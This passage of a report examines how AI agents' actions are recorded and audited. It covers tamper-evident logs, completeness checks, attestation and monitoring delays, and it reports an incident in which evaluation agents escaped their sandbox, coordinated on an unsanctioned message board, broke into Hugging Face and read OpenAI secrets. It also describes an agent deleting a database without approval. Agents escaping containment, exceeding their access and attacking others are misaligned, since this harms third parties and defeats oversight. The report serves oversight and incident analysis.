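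Küsters bases his argument on two provisions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 55(1)(c) requires developers to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk that are already on the market. The model in July was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so Küsters finds no clear way for a report to reach the AI Office. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities before release. He notes that aviation's independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

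The exemption in Article 2(8), as adopted in 2024, doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that OpenAI's test became real-world testing when the agent accidentally escaped and attacked another company's servers. But that would be a strained reading, because the provision is about how developers plan their tests, and OpenAI intended to test its model in a closed environment.

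The code of practice addresses the problem better, but only partly. Its risk assessments begin before release, so a developer that later put the model on the EU market would have to assess the dangers that the incident had revealed. The AI Office might then learn of the incident months after it happened. If the developer never released the model, the AI Office would not learn of the incident this way.

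A wider duty that covered every attempted escape could overwhelm the AI Office with reports and give companies a reason to test less, because developers deliberately provoke failures in tests. A narrower rule could apply only when a test affects someone outside the company. It would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare portal cases, but not a model that fails safely inside its sandbox.

Küsters suggests that the Commission could clarify the matter in the code of practice or in guidance on Article 55, or create a separate reporting system. He wrote in August 2026 that the Commission had yet to address whether the AI Office could investigate such incidents the way aviation authorities do. He warns that until it does, the public may learn of the next incident only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

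## Showing that a record has not been altered

When a developer does disclose an incident, outsiders usually have to rely on records that the developer kept and could have edited. The bank in the previous section has the same problem with its own staff. After the customer complains, a manager could add an approval, dated 1 June, for the wider rollout, and an ordinary file would show no trace of the change. The bank needs a way to show that the record has not been altered, even to an outsider who doesn't trust whoever holds the file.

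The usual method relies on hashes, the short fingerprints that the Flight Recorder uses to identify documents and software. SHA-256, the hash function most of these systems use, turns data of any length into 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who kept an entry's hash can therefore check whether the entry has changed by hashing it again and comparing the two hashes.

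A harmless difference can raise a false alarm, for instance if two programs store an entry's fields in different orders. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder avoids this with a binary format that fixes the field order and allows only one way to write each number.

### Linking entries in a chain

In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 5 of the retailer's eight-entry log records that the agent deleted the live customer table without approval. The engineer who gave the agent its access changes the entry to name the operations manager as the approver. Entry 5 now has a new hash, but entry 6 still contains the old one. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

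The engineer can repair the chain by putting the new hash into entry 6. This changes the hash of entry 6, so entry 7 needs an update too, and then entry 8. A short program can do all this in under a second, and the chain will then pass every check. But the engineer can't change a copy of entry 8's original hash that somebody else already holds.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package for agents, describes the same weakness. An operator can delete a day's entries and rebuild the chain around the gap. The remedy is a witness outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. A witness run by the retailer might reassure the retailer, but it would not prove to customers that the record is unaltered.

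### Checking one entry with a tree

Checking a long chain takes a lot of data. If the witness holds only the latest hash, the retailer can prove that entry 5 belongs to the log only by supplying every entry after it. In a log of a million entries, the retailer could have to hand over almost all of them.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. In the table, h5 is the hash of entry 5, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 joined together, and M is the root.

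| Level | All hashes | Changes if someone edits entry 5 | Needed to check entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | h1 to h8 | h5 | h6 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 | h56 | h78 |
| Fours | h1234, h5678 | h5678 | h1234 |
| Root | M | M | The witness's copy of M |

The retailer gives an auditor entry 5 and the three sibling hashes h6, h78 and h1234. The auditor then:

1. hashes entry 5 to get h5;
2. joins h5 to h6 and hashes them to get h56;
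3. joins h56 to h78 and hashes them to get h5678;
4. joins h1234 to h5678, hashes them and compares the result with the witness's copy of M.

Three siblings suffice because h6 covers one entry, h78 covers two and h1234 covers four, which together with entry 5 makes all eight. If the engineer had altered entry 5, the calculation would produce a different root. To hide the change, the engineer would need false siblings that still led to M, which would require finding two inputs with the same hash.

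Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of about a million entries contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor also learns almost nothing about the other entries.

### Chaining the batches and lodging the result

An agent's log keeps growing, so the Flight Recorder closes a batch after a set number of entries and builds a tree for it. It then links the batches with the formula R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t-1}), where H is the hash function, M_t is the root of batch t's tree, ‖ joins two values, and R_{t-1} is the result for the previous batch. The first batch has no predecessor, so the software uses 32 zero bytes in place of R_{t-1}.

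If the eight entries form batch 3, then R_3 = H(M_3 ‖ R_2). An edit to entry 5 changes M_3, which changes R_3 and every later result. If someone deletes batch 3, the link from batch 4 no longer matches any batch in the log. To check entry 5 against R_3, an auditor needs the three sibling hashes and R_2.

The retailer then gives a copy of R_3 to an outside party, a step called anchoring. R_3 is 32 bytes long and contains nothing readable. The engineer could still rebuild the whole log, but the new R_3 wouldn't match the outside party's copy.

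Anchoring also limits backdating, because an entry can't be newer than the anchor that covers it. If the bank had lodged a result every evening, a manager could still write an approval in July and date it 1 June, but an auditor would see that it first appeared in a batch anchored in July.

### Where the method comes from

According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, Haber and Stornetta first linked hashes in this way to timestamp documents. Schneier and Kelsey applied the idea to logs on a machine that an attacker might later take over, first in a conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, and then in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The machine starts with a secret key that a trusted computer also holds. It uses the key to authenticate an entry, then replaces the key with a hash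 of it and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over finds only the current key and can't recover the earlier keys needed to forge earlier entries. The trusted computer can recalculate every key from the starting one and check the whole log.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, dropped the assumption that the machine starts out honest. They stored the log in a hash tree to make frequent checks practical. For a log of 80 million events, a proof that one event was in the log took 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The machine's operator must also prove that each new root, the hash that summarizes the whole log, extends the old ones.

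*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) uses essentially the same tree for public logs of website certificates. A certificate is a signed file that a browser uses to check that it has reached the genuine site, and the aim was for browsers eventually to reject any certificate missing from the logs. Suppose an auditor kept the root of such a log, h1234, when the log had four entries. When the log has eight entries, the auditor needs only h5678 to calculate M and confirm that the first four are unchanged. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for the actions of AI agents, this system now protects billions of certificates.

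### How well the Flight Recorder detected tampering

Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded 10,000 artificial events in five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. Each batch contained 100 events. The table gives times in microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) and milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). The slowest 1 percent of entries took at least the time in the third column.

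| Configuration | Median time per entry | Slowest 1 percent | Bytes per entry | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20 µs | 31 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6 µs | 10 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain added | 48 µs | 77 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle tree added | 49 µs | 4 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
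| Anchoring added | 48 µs | 30 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 48 microseconds and 512 bytes that the paper says the full system "adds" are totals. Compared with the plain log, it adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, which nobody would notice in an agent that waits seconds for each reply from a model. Closing a batch takes longer because the software must build the tree and sign the message to the blockchain. The 30 milliseconds don't include sending that message, which the researchers expect a working system to do in the background.

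The researchers tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in the log: the last two entries and eight others spread through it. The chain scored 90 percent because it detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. In both cases it missed the change to the last entry, because no later entry stored that entry's hash. An edit to a random entry would almost never hit the last one, so the chain would normally detect more than 90 percent of such edits. None of the configurations raised a false alarm.

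Forks are a more serious problem. A log has forked when two versions of it share a beginning and then differ. Each version is consistent on its own, so an auditor who sees only one finds nothing wrong. The retailer's engineer creates a fork by editing entry 5 and rebuilding entries 6 to 8. The simpler edit and deletion tests left the later hashes unchanged, so they simulate a clumsy intruder more than an insider who knows how the log works. Neither the chain nor the tree revealed any of the ten forks. Anchoring revealed them all, but the researchers had anchored the genuine version first and compared the forked version with it.

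### What anchoring costs

The test anchored its results on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 deposits on a test network, measured the computation each one used, and multiplied that amount by assumed fees. The table shows the projected cost of anchoring 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper secondary network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk. The second column assumes one event per second.

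| Events per batch | Longest wait before anchoring | Secondary network | Ethereum's main chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The cost depends on the number of deposits, not on the size of the log entries. The main chain is 3,000 times as expensive only because the researchers assumed its fees were 3,000 times as high. They also assumed a price of $2,500 for ether, the currency used to pay the fees, so the dollar amounts could be very different in another month.

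For the retailer, even a large error wouldn't matter much on the secondary network. A job of 41 steps fits into one batch, and anchoring it there would cost about a quarter of a cent, compared with 31 cents for the model calls. Anchoring the same batch on the main chain would cost almost $7.

### Choosing whom to trust

A blockchain is one of several places to anchor a log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which also proposes blockchain anchoring for agents' records, acknowledges that timestamping services and transparency logs may offer similar protection under different assumptions about trust. It warns that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log is kept inside the operator's own systems, even if nobody can delete entries.

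| Anchor | How it works | Whom a checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Someone signs a hash of the log with a private key | Whoever holds the key |
| Transparency log | An outside service adds the hash to a public Merkle tree | The service, though others can catch it if they compare the roots it gives them |
| Timestamping authority | A specialised service signs the hash together with the time | The authority |
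| Public blockchain | The hash goes into a ledger that no single organisation runs | No single organisation, but the network must keep running and not reverse old deposits |

A signed digest is the weakest choice if the signer has a stake in the outcome. Amazon Web Services (AWS) signs digests of the activity logs that its CloudTrail service keeps for customers. These signed digests would protect the retailer's log from its own engineer. A signed digest would be less convincing in a dispute like the one between PocketOS and its cloud host if the host had signed it.

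Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is best when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. Services Australia, for example, had no reason to agree on one with OpenAI before the Medicare intrusion. If OpenAI had anchored its agents' transcripts on a public blockchain in June, the agency could have checked in September that the text OpenAI gave it was unchanged, without relying on a witness that OpenAI had chosen.

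The paper concedes that simpler methods are enough in many cases. It considers a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. For two parties that have agreed on an auditor, it says a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. None of these alternatives was tested against the paper's own system.

The case for blockchains is also weaker because the parties still need to know which deposits count. A dishonest company could anchor two versions of its log from two accounts and later reveal only the more flattering one. The paper proposes that each company announce its official account separately, for example in a signed statement. The company must do this before the dispute, so the parties still need some preparation. An agency that had never dealt with a company could also decide afterwards to accept a timestamp from a well-known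 authority.

A timestamping authority therefore seems sufficient for most business relationships, including the retailer's. The retailer could name an authority in its existing contracts with the developer and the cloud host. Other designs for agents' records also use such authorities. *NovaFabric* combines a signature, a timestamp from an authority and a Merkle log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a revision of the Internet-Draft described in "What each log entry should contain", adds an optional field for these timestamps and recommends them for agents at the top two of its five levels of identity checking.

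A simpler approach is to send each entry immediately to a computer that someone else controls. Schneier and Kelsey noted that a constant, fast and reliable connection to a trusted computer would make their method unnecessary. With this approach, though, the other party has to store the whole log rather than 32 bytes per batch.

### Opening three entries without the rest

An auditor may need to read only three entries out of a thousand, and the others may contain customers' data. The Flight Recorder can therefore encrypt the contents of each entry with a separate key. The software derives the keys in two steps from one master secret:

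- The key for batch t is K_t = HKDF(master secret, batch number).
- The key for entry i in that batch is k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, entry identifier).

HKDF is a standard one-way calculation for making keys. The retailer can recreate any entry's key from the master secret, but an auditor with three entry keys can't calculate the batch key or the key to a fourth entry. The auditor decrypts the three entries, hashes their contents and checks the hashes against the anchored result. Every entry's tool name and time remain unencrypted, so if the retailer hands over that part of the log, the auditor can choose which entries to open instead of accepting the retailer's selection.

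The protection depends on the retailer disclosing only the entry keys. If a court orders it to hand over the batch key, the recipient can read every entry in the batch. The hashes can also reveal what an encrypted entry says if it has only a few possible contents, such as "approved" or "refused", because someone could hash each possibility and see which one matches.

Destroying one entry's key doesn't make that entry permanently unreadable, because the retailer could derive the key again from the keys that produced it. The retailer would have to destroy or replace those keys too. "Who may read the records, and who answers for what they show" discusses the duty to delete personal data.

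Schneier and Kelsey had a similar scheme, in which each entry's key also depended on the entry's type. A reader with permission to see only network events, for example, had to ask the trusted computer for each key. If the reader misstated an entry's type to get around the restriction, the key they received wouldn't open the entry.

### When the hashes match but the record is no use

Hashes protect an entry only after the software has written it. Once an intruder controls the machine that writes the log, new entries can be false and still have valid hashes. Schneier and Kelsey concluded that no security measure could protect those entries, and the Flight Recorder has the same limit. Frequent anchoring helps only with entries written before the intrusion. If the software logs one event per second and anchors entries in batches of 100, an intruder could rewrite up to about 100 seconds of genuine,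 unanchored history. The section "Live monitoring and later reconstruction: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026" covers a case of falsified transcripts. Hashes also can't help with events that never reached the log, which "Showing that nothing is missing from a record" covers.

An anchored hash also can't replace a backup, because the data can't be recovered from it. If PocketOS had kept the agent's log on the same storage as its database, the agent's one call might have deleted both. The hash would have proved that a log had existed, but not what was in it. Schneier and Kelsey suggested preventing deletions, rather than just revealing them, by using media that a computer can write to but not erase, such as recordable CDs or paper printouts. A company can now use write-once storage or keep a copy with another provider.

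Finally, as Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing," so somebody has to run the check. An auditor also needs to notice if expected deposits stop arriving, because a company that delays anchoring has more time to rewrite its log.

Certificate Transparency shows what can happen when nobody checks the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes 12 certificates that Fina, a Croatian certificate issuer, created without permission for the address of a Cloudflare public service. The first dated from February 2024. Fina had submitted them to the public logs, so anyone could have found them. Cloudflare runs some of these logs and a service that warns its customers about unauthorised certificates, but the service didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses like this one. Cloudflare also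 hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains, because they produced too many notifications to review by hand. It learned of the certificates from a public mailing list in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first one. It had misjudged two direct reports in the preceding days. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

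## Showing that nothing is missing from a record

A log can pass every check in the previous section and still lack the event that matters most. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example. A firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and a person must approve every email with an attachment. The agent's log lists three such emails, with valid signatures and an intact hash chain. But the mail gateway, the server that every outgoing email must pass through, delivered four from the agent's account.

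The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its software didn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm can't tell which from these two records. It knows about the fourth email only because the mail gateway keeps its own log.

Zhao proves that checking the agent's log alone cannot reveal an email that the operator left out. Suppose the agent sent two approved emails in March, and the log lists both. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent a third email without approval and the operator had omitted it, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Signing or anchoring the log doesn't help, because the third email was never in it. If the list of approvals is complete, one unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approves every email. To support the claim, the firm needs a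 record that would have revealed any unapproved email.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log written by a coding agent's harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. They then made the harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check on all 28, while a record kept outside the harness exposed every falsehood. Reading the logs closely didn't help with the omissions. One AI model judged 8 of the 14 incomplete logs unfaithful, but it also judged 11 of 14 accurate logs unfaithful.

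### Why entries are missing

Some events are missing from a record because nobody has built a way to record them. In March 2026, Anthropic warned business customers that its audit logs and data exports didn't cover Cowork, one of its agent products, and told those who needed an audit trail not to use it for regulated work. It has since added Cowork to the interface that companies use to retrieve such records, as it announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, but the first version still left out sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The activity feed includes only events that happen after a company switches the interface on, according to Anthropic's FAQ, *Compliance API 常见问题*.

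A narrower gap can be hard to spot. SWE-agent's harness accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects them all and prompts it to send one, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected a call's arguments. The missing calls did no damage because they were never run, but an investigator would want to know what the model had tried to do.

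An action can also take an unlogged route, such as a second connection to the database that the retailer's software doesn't watch.

Software can also lose entries when several programs write to one log at the same time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that two programs lost 9.66 percent of entries without an error message, and eight lost 31.32 percent. The Flight Recorder avoids this by passing all entries through a single writer.

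Finally, the operator may withhold an entry by never writing it or by removing it before handing over the log. If accused, the operator can reply that the system never recorded such events. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, would have the operator publish a signed list before the system starts. The list names the channels the operator will record and the known channels it won't. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that the operator never promised to keep from evidence that has gone missing.

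### The missing Copilot entries

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. He noticed that the log had no entries for some files Copilot had read. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* gives his account of what followed. He reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. On 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

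Microsoft also declined to give the flaw a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a security vulnerability. It told Korman that it issues these numbers when customers have to take action, and that this fix would install itself. But the automatic fix applied only to future entries, so a company that had relied on the log in an investigation that spring had reason to review that investigation. heise online's *AI assistant* confirms that Microsoft informed neither customers nor the public.

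The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) and describes no specific harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company would normally look for improper access in the same log that was missing the entries.

### A gateway that every call must pass

The most direct way to close unlogged routes is to make the agent send every tool call through a tool gateway, a program that logs each call and passes it on. The gateway alone must hold the database password, and the database must refuse connections from anywhere else. Otherwise, the agent could reach the database without the gateway logging it.

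Dai and colleagues enforced such a restriction on the network. In 84 of their runs, the agent could connect to the outside only through a program that logged its traffic with the model, and no other outside connection succeeded. Sardianos and colleagues propose placing recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. They haven't built or measured the design.

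The gateway should log each request before carrying it out, then log the result. If it carried out the call first and crashed before writing the entry, the action would leave no trace. With the request logged first, a crash between the two entries would leave a request without a result, and an investigator would know to check what happened. The retailer must also decide what the gateway does when the log is unavailable. Blocking all calls keeps the record complete but stops the agent's work.

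A gateway records the calls that pass through it, but one call can trigger many actions. If the agent sends a script containing 500 database commands, the gateway may log only one call. The retailer would need the database's own log to see all 500 commands.

### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

The gateway can number each call as it arrives so that lost entries leave a visible gap. If entry 119 disappears, a reader sees that 118 is followed by 120. The gateway must assign the number, because if the logging program did so when writing the entry, an entry lost before reaching that program would leave no gap.

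Readers can't tell from entry numbers that the end of a log is missing, because nothing follows the last entry. They can tell if the gateway also writes heartbeats, which are entries made at fixed intervals even when nothing happens. Suppose the retailer's gateway writes one every minute with the total number of tool calls so far. Entry 118, at 14:32, counts 40 calls, and entry 120, at 14:33, counts 41. If entry 119 is missing, the reader knows that it was a tool call made during that minute. If the heartbeats stop at 14:32, the log is broken or somebody has cut it short, whereas in a log without heartbeats the agent might only have been idle.

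Both methods depend on whoever runs the gateway being honest, or at least on somebody else receiving the heartbeats promptly. An engineer who controls the gateway could leave out the deletion before it got a number. The Flight Recorder also numbers its entries, but Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that nobody could detect such an omission within a batch from the log alone. They say explicitly that their system doesn't try to guarantee completeness.

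### Proving which program ran

Attestation reduces the need to trust that engineer. The hardware signs a statement about which software it is running. This depends on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area where the hardware encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read or alter it. The retailer could use one as follows.

1. It publishes the gateway's code, so that anyone can build the program and calculate its hash.
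2. It starts the gateway inside the trusted execution environment.
3. The hardware hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program.

The auditor no longer has to assume that the retailer left logging switched on, but must assume that the published program logs every call and that the agent can't bypass it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this approach to future work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an attested hash is little use to someone who doesn't know what the program does, so a company that keeps its code secret gains much less from attestation. Attesting the agent instead of the gateway isn't enough, because an attested agent can still acquire new tools unnoticed, according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026).

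The hash also leaves a gap around settings, because it covers only the program as it loads. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attested gateway for calls to models and notes that no such hash can fix every routing choice in advance, so its design checks each request against the customer's rules. The paper also cites a measurement of 428 ordinary gateways that found malicious code inserted into returned tool calls. A gateway has access to prompts and passwords as well as actions, so a malicious one can do more damage than a faulty log.

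Companies can also run the model itself in protected hardware. NVIDIA's recent AI chips extend the protected area to the GPU, an arrangement called confidential computing. The slowdown has become small enough to be a minor objection for most uses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured it on NVIDIA's H100 chip, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on the newer B200.

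| Study | Chip and work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, answering requests | 4–8 percent, less with larger batches and longer inputs |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering requests, well-configured software | About 1–3 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering requests, standard software | 30–40 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13 percent |

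Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low overhead, though they report that NVIDIA found much the same. They compared each workload on the same machine with the protection on and off. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works.

Hardware attestation is not always reliable. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported that researchers with physical access to servers had extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines with Intel and AMD processors. Someone with such a key can make unprotected software look protected, including AI work meant to run in NVIDIA's confidential mode. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

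How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. For the retailer, the attacker would have to be someone inside the cloud host's data centre. When a developer uses its own chips to prove to an inspector how much training it has done, the developer has both physical access and a reason to cheat. Rahman and Tajdari's method for detecting training relies on tamper-resistant hardware in that situation, so an inspector would also want seals, visits or a meter that the developer doesn't control.

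### Comparing records from two writers

The retailer would most want attestation for models that customers reach over the internet, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* describes trusted hardware as mostly unavailable for these models. Comparing records is easier to start, because other parties often already hold a record. Zhao recommends that every organisation name a second writer for each important kind of action, such as the mail gateway for emails, and compare the two records in both directions. An event that only the second writer recorded is missing from the agent's log, while an event that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened.

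Dai and colleagues tested this with a second record of all traffic between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. On the 84 runs, comparing the logs with this record under rules fixed beforehand exposed 29 of 30 planted omissions and 35 of 36 invented or altered passages, with no false alarms on the unaltered logs. The second record also exactly matched the developer's stored copies of all 708 model calls. Checking against those copies guards against an operator who rewrites both records, but it would not be possible for a customer whose contract forbids the developer to keep data.

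Recording at both points was necessary. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the traffic with the model contained the same false result as the log. The record of processes still held the test program's own failure code, which exposed all 11 such runs. These results are strong, but they cover only short tasks, as no run lasted more than seven minutes. The second record, as the researchers stored it, took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked.

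### A gap of 3 million tokens

A simpler check is for the retailer to compare its agents' log with its bill. Suppose the log adds up to 38 million tokens for September, and the developer has billed the retailer for 41 million. This difference doesn't prove that the log is missing entries, because the bill may be wrong or the two may count different things. For instance, if the retailer's software counted only the visible text, the model's hidden reasoning could account for all 3 million extra tokens.

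If the log instead copies the count that comes with each reply, and the bill is right, some calls on the retailer's account are missing from the log for that month. Three million tokens would cover almost seven runs as long as the customer-table clean-up. The total doesn't identify the agent, the request or any tool call that followed. To find out more, the retailer has to match individual calls by their identifiers. It might find the following:

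| Calls on the bill but not in September's log | Tokens | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting | 1.2 million | The software sent the requests again and logged only the second attempts |
| Calls around midnight at the end of the month | 0.7 million | The log dates them to October because it uses another time zone |
| Calls from an unfamiliar network address | 1.1 million | None yet |

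The first row shows a fault in the log, the second is harmless, and the third needs an investigation. An employee may have borrowed the agent's key for a project, or an intruder may have stolen it. The retailer can't tell which from the bill, and can learn what those calls contained only if someone kept the text.

The totals in the log and the bill could match even if the log were incomplete. If the retailer had bought the agent as a finished service, one vendor might supply both the log and the bill, and a call that its software failed to count would be missing from both. The same problem arises when a developer runs agents on its own models, because no outside company bills it for them. The agent could also have used another company's model, or one on the retailer's own machines, and those tokens would not appear on this bill.

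Small gaps can also hide many calls. If the retailer ignored gaps below 1 percent, it could miss up to 410,000 tokens, enough for 22 calls as large as the one that deleted the customer table. A script that the agent had left running could delete a table without using any tokens. To catch that, the retailer would have to compare its tool log with the cloud host's record of database requests and look for a deletion at 14:32 that is missing from the tool log.

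## Live monitoring and later reconstruction: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Even a complete log couldn't have saved the retailer's customer table unless somebody had acted on it in time. Four delays separate an agent's action from a response:

- Recording: the event has to reach the log.
- Detection: a rule, a model or a person has to flag it.
- Triage: a person has to decide whether the alert is real and how serious it is.
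- Action: someone has to stop the run or withdraw its access.

Live monitoring prevents harm only if these four delays add up to less time than the harm takes. Suppose the retailer's log receives each entry within a second and a monitor checks the log every five minutes. The engineer on duty needs 20 minutes to understand an alert and two more to block the agent's account. The response could then come 27 minutes after the event. That would stop an agent that spends an afternoon copying customer records to another company, but not one that deletes the table in a single call. A faster monitor would save at most five of the 27 minutes. For instant, irreversible actions, the retailer needs a rule that blocks the call before it runs.

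### Why most alerts are false

Triage takes so much work partly because harmful runs are rare. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, ten of which are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 percent of harmful runs and 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

| | Runs | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would occupy 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A reviewer who checked 100 of them would have a 41 percent chance of finding no real ones, and might start to dismiss the rest.

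Reducing false alarms helps the reviewers more than improving detection. A perfect detection rate would add one real alert a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would remove 900 false ones. But a monitor with a stricter threshold usually misses more harmful runs. The developer could instead add a second automated check. If that check passed on 90 percent of the real alerts and 5 percent of the false ones, people would receive about 58 alerts a day, eight of them real. This assumes the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

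### The signals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. One was an unreleased research model and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

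The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None described |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning of the internal network, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
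| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, then resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI system | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
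| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and they connect the two incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | |

In May and June, recording and detection worked. Staff saw the behaviour, and a month later a tool raised an alert that responders traced to the right evaluation. The failure was in triage and action, because the people who knew about the activity let it continue. An alert from a hacking test may be easy to excuse, since the agents are supposed to hack something. OpenAI doesn't say who advised against stopping the run or why. With hindsight, the company accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

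By 5 July, OpenAI had more evidence but hadn't connected it. One team had seen a message board in May, and the June responders had linked the scanning to one, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests. Agents reached the internet again within a day or so.

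Agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, but OpenAI did not begin stopping ExploitGym runs until more than eight days later, mainly because it failed to detect the attack sooner. OpenAI had transcripts of the runs, but its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research. The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Triage and action then took over five and a half hours, during which agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI credential store.

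One weakness in OpenAI's records was that many research workloads shared a single credential for the internal service, as the retailer's three agents shared the "ops-agent" account. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. Sharing it made the events harder to reconstruct, but doesn't explain why the June run continued.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. It did so even though it probably had no duty to report, because the EU AI Act exempts testing before release.

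### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI model sorts the company's security alerts and that a combination of signals exposed the attack. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first loss of internal data. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that triage had been slower than the company wanted.

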